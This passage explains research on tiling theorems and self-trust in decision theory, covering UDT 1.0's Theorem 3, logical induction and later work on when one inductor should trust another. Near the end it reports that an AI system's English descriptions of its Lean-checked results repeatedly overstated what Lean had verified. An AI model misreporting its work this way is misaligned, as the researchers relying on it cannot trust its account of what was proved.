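- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The robot is certain that in the afternoon it will take the action that scores best on its own. In symbols, P(the afternoon action is L) = 1.

Theorem 3 says that under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof starts from the value of an arbitrary self-modifying action m, and all the maxima over x are over N:

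```
1.  now(m)  =  joint(m̂, b)                               Fine-Grained Fairness
2.          ≤  max over x of joint(x, b)                  m̂ is in N
3.          ≤  max over x and y of joint(x, y)            b is one of the y's
4.          ≤  max over x of E[U | morning x,
                                   afternoon J]           Faith in Joint Argmax
5.          =  max over x of E[U | morning x,
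                                   afternoon L]           Action Coordination
6.          =  max over x of now(x)                       Knowledge of Decision

Procedure
```

The last step holds because the robot is already certain that its afternoon action is L, so supposing that it is L adds no information. Under Limited Self-Modification, m affects only one later response, so two actions are enough for the whole proof. Each expectation is defined only if its condition has positive probability.

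In the bills example, soldering forces the robot to take the $10, so now(solder) is 10, and the best pair also gives 10. If the robot expects 10 from leaving the choice to its afternoon self, it has no reason to solder. In the morning, it needs to know only that its afternoon self will take L, not that its afternoon self will take the $10. Demski and colleagues therefore count the result as consistent with the Vingean principle.

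Action Coordination excludes the two buttons when q is 0.2, because the best single response is red but the best pair is two greens. An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, relies on a stronger assumption, that the robot is certain that learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best.

The limits on self-modification are severe. Demski and colleagues think a better theorem could relax them considerably, but doubt they can remove the limits entirely for an agent that learns. A permanent change to the agent has consequences that never end, so the agent cannot have seen them all at any finite time.

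### What Faith in Joint Argmax excludes

Faith in Joint Argmax sounds harmless, since the best option is by definition at least as good as any other. But suppose that the robot values the afternoon actions like this in the morning:

```
take the $10                               10
take the $5                                 5
take whatever my maximization returns       0.2 · 10  +  0.8 · 5  =  6
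```

The first two lines come from questions about named actions. For the third, the robot has to predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done, and it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the result will be to take the $10. So it expects to gain $4 by hardwiring itself to take the $10. A parent with these beliefs would likewise install S10 instead of a successor that compares the bills.

With these bills, S10 is a good choice. But suppose the parent values the $10 at 10 only because it hasn't noticed that the bill is counterfeit, and the successor's longer calculation would have revealed this. By hard-coding the choice, the parent replaces a good decision with its own mistake. This problem is especially likely when a parent builds a successor to think about questions the parent hasn't had time for.

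Faith in Joint Argmax rules out these beliefs by requiring the third value to be at least 10. Demski and colleagues stress that this is a strong assumption, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The robot has to know that its maximization will find the best action, and also know or overestimate how much that action is worth. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A logically omniscient robot would satisfy the assumption automatically, since it would already know which bill J is.

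The assumption is an inequality, so an overestimate satisfies it. A robot that expects 50 from its afternoon self does not want to solder, however badly that self will actually do. Theorem 3 therefore describes what an agent prefers, and the agent's trust in itself could still be misplaced.

The theorem also requires the robot to have expectations about its own expectations, because the definitions of J and L contain them. This can lead to contradictions. Demski and colleagues point to a 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others that avoids these contradictions but can't run on a real computer. They describe their theorems as sketches and say that a realistic version needs a theory of beliefs for agents that haven't finished calculating.

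### Logical induction

The leading candidate for such a theory is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookie knows exactly as much as the person betting. If someone can win money from you because they have computed more digits of √2, that doesn't show a flaw in your beliefs. But the usual argument lets the bookie use every logical consequence of your beliefs, including those you haven't worked out.

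Logical induction requires only that the agent not be *easy* to exploit. A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the sentence's probability, and revises its prices every day. For example, a share in "D(1,000) takes the $10" pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that run quickly and buy and sell shares at these prices. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

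Suppose the inductor prices D(10) on the first day, D(100) on the second, D(1,000) on the third, and so on. Soon no known method can compute the digits in the time a trader has. If half of the digits are 1 and no quick method predicts which, the prices must approach one half, because a trader could profit if they kept departing from it. The inductor can therefore assign sensible probabilities to a successor's possible actions long before anyone can compute which one it will take.

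This guarantee applies only in the long run. Early prices can be almost anything, and the inductor may never correct its price for a bet that no one can settle. If the successor never takes the $10, no one can settle a bet on what it would get if it did.

### An agent that trusts itself for a fixed number of steps

Logical inductors have had a tiling theorem since 2018. *Seeking Collaborators* calls it a "limited tiling result" for decision theory based on logical induction and credits it to "Sam", presumably Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on a related modification of logical induction.

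The agent in the theorem chooses 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many turns. Its utility function takes the entire sequence of choices as its input and returns a number. Some program can compute it to any desired accuracy from a long enough opening stretch of the sequence. On each turn, the agent uses its prices to estimate the utility of two sequences, and chooses the better one:

```
my past choices,  then 0,  then whatever I go on to choose
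my past choices,  then 1,  then whatever I go on to choose
```

Let B be any quick program that could choose the actions instead, and let k be a fixed number of turns. The theorem is that as time passes, the agent's expected gain from letting B make its next k choices either approaches zero or becomes negative. The theorem uses rescaled utilities because a single late choice affects the total so little that the gain would otherwise approach zero even if B's choices were better. The agent therefore learns not to prefer B's choices to its own.

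The main assumption is that the agent's expectation for "I take an action" approaches its expectation for the particular action it takes. This is close to Faith in Joint Argmax, since both require a description to be worth as much as what it describes. When the agent has made all its own past choices, a trader can usually enforce the assumption. If the two expectations differed, the trader could buy at the lower one and sell at the higher one, and the agent's action would settle the bets. But the theorem also requires the assumption to hold when B has made up to k of the preceding choices, and the agent has little experience of such histories.

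Some environments violate the assumption even without B. Suppose the world predicts which of two actions the agent will choose, then rewards that action with 0 and the other with 1. If the agent can't tell which action the world has predicted, it values each named action at one half. But it values "whatever I choose" at 0, because it always chooses the predicted action. As with the bills worth 6 and 10, the agent would rather commit to a named action than leave the decision to itself.

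The theorem's counterfactuals also come from the problem statement. The utility function takes every action as an input, so the agent can substitute choices it didn't make and compute what they would have earned, without having to infer their effects from experience or from its own code. As a result, the agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, learns to cross Demski's troll bridge, and refuses to pay when it gets the letter about termites. But it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because substituting a different choice leaves the prediction unchanged. It also can't handle a version of counterfactual mugging in which an unknown mathematical fact replaces the coin.

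B has to be simple enough for the agent to work out its choices in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a B that looks at the environment or the agent's own future prices, because the agent can't replace "whatever B does" with a list of actions. This excludes most successors a parent would want to install, since a successor as powerful as its parent would need to respond to what it sees.

The fixed number k is another restriction. The proof first shows that the agent trusts itself for one step, uses this to show that it trusts itself for two, and so on. Each stage relies on prices that become accurate only in the limit. If k grew over time, new conditions could keep appearing before the old ones were close to holding. A simplified comparison is a swimmer who must complete 1,000 strokes to reach an island. If she gives herself a 99.9% chance of completing each stroke after the last, then by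 her own estimate she has only about a 37% chance of getting there. She may stay on the beach even though swimming all the way would be the best plan.

The agent can use its future self's opinion only if that self still remembers the relevant information. A future self that has forgotten that B chose some of the past actions may assume that it chose them itself, and its opinion will then be about a different history.

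### Unfinished calculations and updateless choice

A designer could try to make this agent updateless so that it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. UDT chooses by the agent's original beliefs, but a logical inductor's original prices are largely arbitrary. An updateless successor would therefore have to follow beliefs that nobody had reason to hold, including beliefs about arithmetic.

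It also isn't obvious what such an agent observes. Thinking changes its beliefs even when it receives nothing from outside, so the usual list of observations doesn't include everything that changes them. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire list of prices as its observation, so that a policy gives an action for every possible list. But UDT has to assign probabilities to its possible observations, and the inductor doesn't price a sentence stating all of today's prices, because that sentence is much longer than any it prices today.

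They describe unpublished work by Eisenstat that addresses this problem. His construction, Bayesian logical induction, adds prices for these long sentences so that each day's change in belief amounts to learning the new price list. Today's price must then be the average of tomorrow's possible prices. For example, if the inductor assigns equal probability to a sentence's price being 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, today's price must be 0.5.

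The rule allows an odd solution in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The averages are then correct, but any change in price has probability zero, so the agent has nothing to condition on when it learns something. Demski and colleagues conclude that the rule needs supplementing.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, even in sentences too long for the agent to have considered. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work with unfinished calculations, but they have no proof. In an earlier attempt, Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they consider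 not very good, and they did not get a tiling theorem.

### Allowing for mistakes

Demski's second paper on trust, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes a different part of Theorem 3. The theorem puts self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumes they always have their intended effect. The paper instead lets the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic for a robot, whose ordinary movements might damage its circuits. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

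Both papers come from the ILIAD conferences on AI alignment. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes their journal as an attempt to connect academia with the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, and says the journal pays its reviewers.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from Theorem 3 and claims to remove the need for omniscience. It appears on a personal website, not in a journal. The site's owner is a mathematics PhD student who signs as Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation, so the author is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

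Its first theorem allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by some amount ε. Line 4 of the proof above then has "+ ε" on its right-hand side, and the term stays unchanged in the later lines. The agent can therefore prefer a self-modifying action by at most ε. For the robot that expected 6 instead of 10, ε is 4, the amount it expected to gain by soldering.

The third theorem does the same for the other two assumptions about the agent's knowledge. It relies on a short lemma. Suppose that two conditions C and C′ coincide whenever some event G happens, and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Then:

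```
E[U | C]   ≤   E[U | C′]  +  P(not G | C)  +  P(not G | C′)
```

For Action Coordination, G is the event that L and J are the same action. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to L and J differing under each condition, the loss in step 5 of the proof is at most 2% of the range of possible utilities. With payoffs from 0 to $10, that is 20 cents. The errors from the three assumptions add up, so a parent that is nearly sure of them has little reason to modify its successor. These two theorems follow from the arguments given, and they are useful because no real agent could satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 exactly.

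The rest of the paper argues that the errors vanish as the agent learns. From the second theorem on, the argument also assumes that the agent chooses both actions of a pair together in every round. This solves the two-button problem, but it also removes much of the question of trust, because the agent no longer leaves the second action to a later choice it can't predict. Demski and colleagues made the same criticism of their own result for UDT 1.1.

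The paper assumes that the agent's estimates come to match the true average payoffs, and it uses the conditions on price coherence that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would be enough. It also needs one of three further assumptions:

| Further assumption | What it requires | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Branch independence | Learning one action doesn't change the probabilities of the other, and one morning action is best whatever happens in the afternoon | The two buttons fail it, since the better first press depends on the second |
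| Domination | The morning action the agent takes is best for every afternoon action | The agent may never reach the best pair overall |
| Exploration | The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely | An agent that acts only once can't do this, and one of the pairs may destroy it |

With exploration, the paper also assumes that each pair has a constant average payoff. This isn't true in the last section's version of Newcomb's problem, where the payoff for taking the closed box changed with the learner's policy.

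Even under all these assumptions, only the average error goes to zero over time. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself only on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After 1,000 rounds it has erred on just three, and its average error keeps falling towards zero. But one permanent rewrite could be enough to cause harm. The paper's bounds on error are therefore more convincing than its claim to have removed omniscience.

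### One inductor judging another

Self-trust leaves out the possibility, important to a parent, that the successor has beliefs of its own. *Tiling Without Omniscience* uses a single set of probabilities to compare keeping the agent with modifying it. It acknowledges that a successor running its own logical inductor would add a second set, and that one of the paper's main steps would then need a new proof. It suggests using ideas from *Communication & Trust*, so that the parent would pass on the questions that matter for the decision and a commitment about how to reason about them, without predicting the successor's actions.

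Demski now studies when one inductor should trust another. The first represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the second represents the progress of AI. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a research programme that pairs fellows with mentors, he has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and wants a model closer to the development of real AI systems. Both inductors update on what they learn, so the model leaves out updatelessness.

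In *What comes with cheap math?*, a progress report from 2026, Demski describes a project on this question with Anson Berns. They are translating results from *Deference Done Better*, which is about when to defer to someone else's judgment, into the setting of logical induction. This gives them an abstract criterion for when an inductor is trustworthy. They then check whether specific proposals for building one meet it. Berns looks mostly for negative results and Demski for positive ones.

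Most of the mathematics came from an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski asked to check everything in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. He had not read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements of the theorems. Several times, he and Berns had found large gaps between the AI's English descriptions of results and what Lean had verified. Demski thinks there is a fair chance that the material contains real results, but he has not yet presented a theorem he has checked and written up himself.

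Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real parent and successor. Demski warns that it is easy to patch a failed argument by adding an assumption. This matters especially for tiling theorems, because a condition such as Faith in Joint Argmax can assume most of the trust that the theorem is supposed to justify.

Demski also notes that the model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would therefore be a poor guide for a parent choosing between One and Two if a predictor was going to read the program. Demski adds that the model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction helps cause what it predicts. A parent makes such a prediction if its low estimate of the $10 leads its successor to leave the bill.
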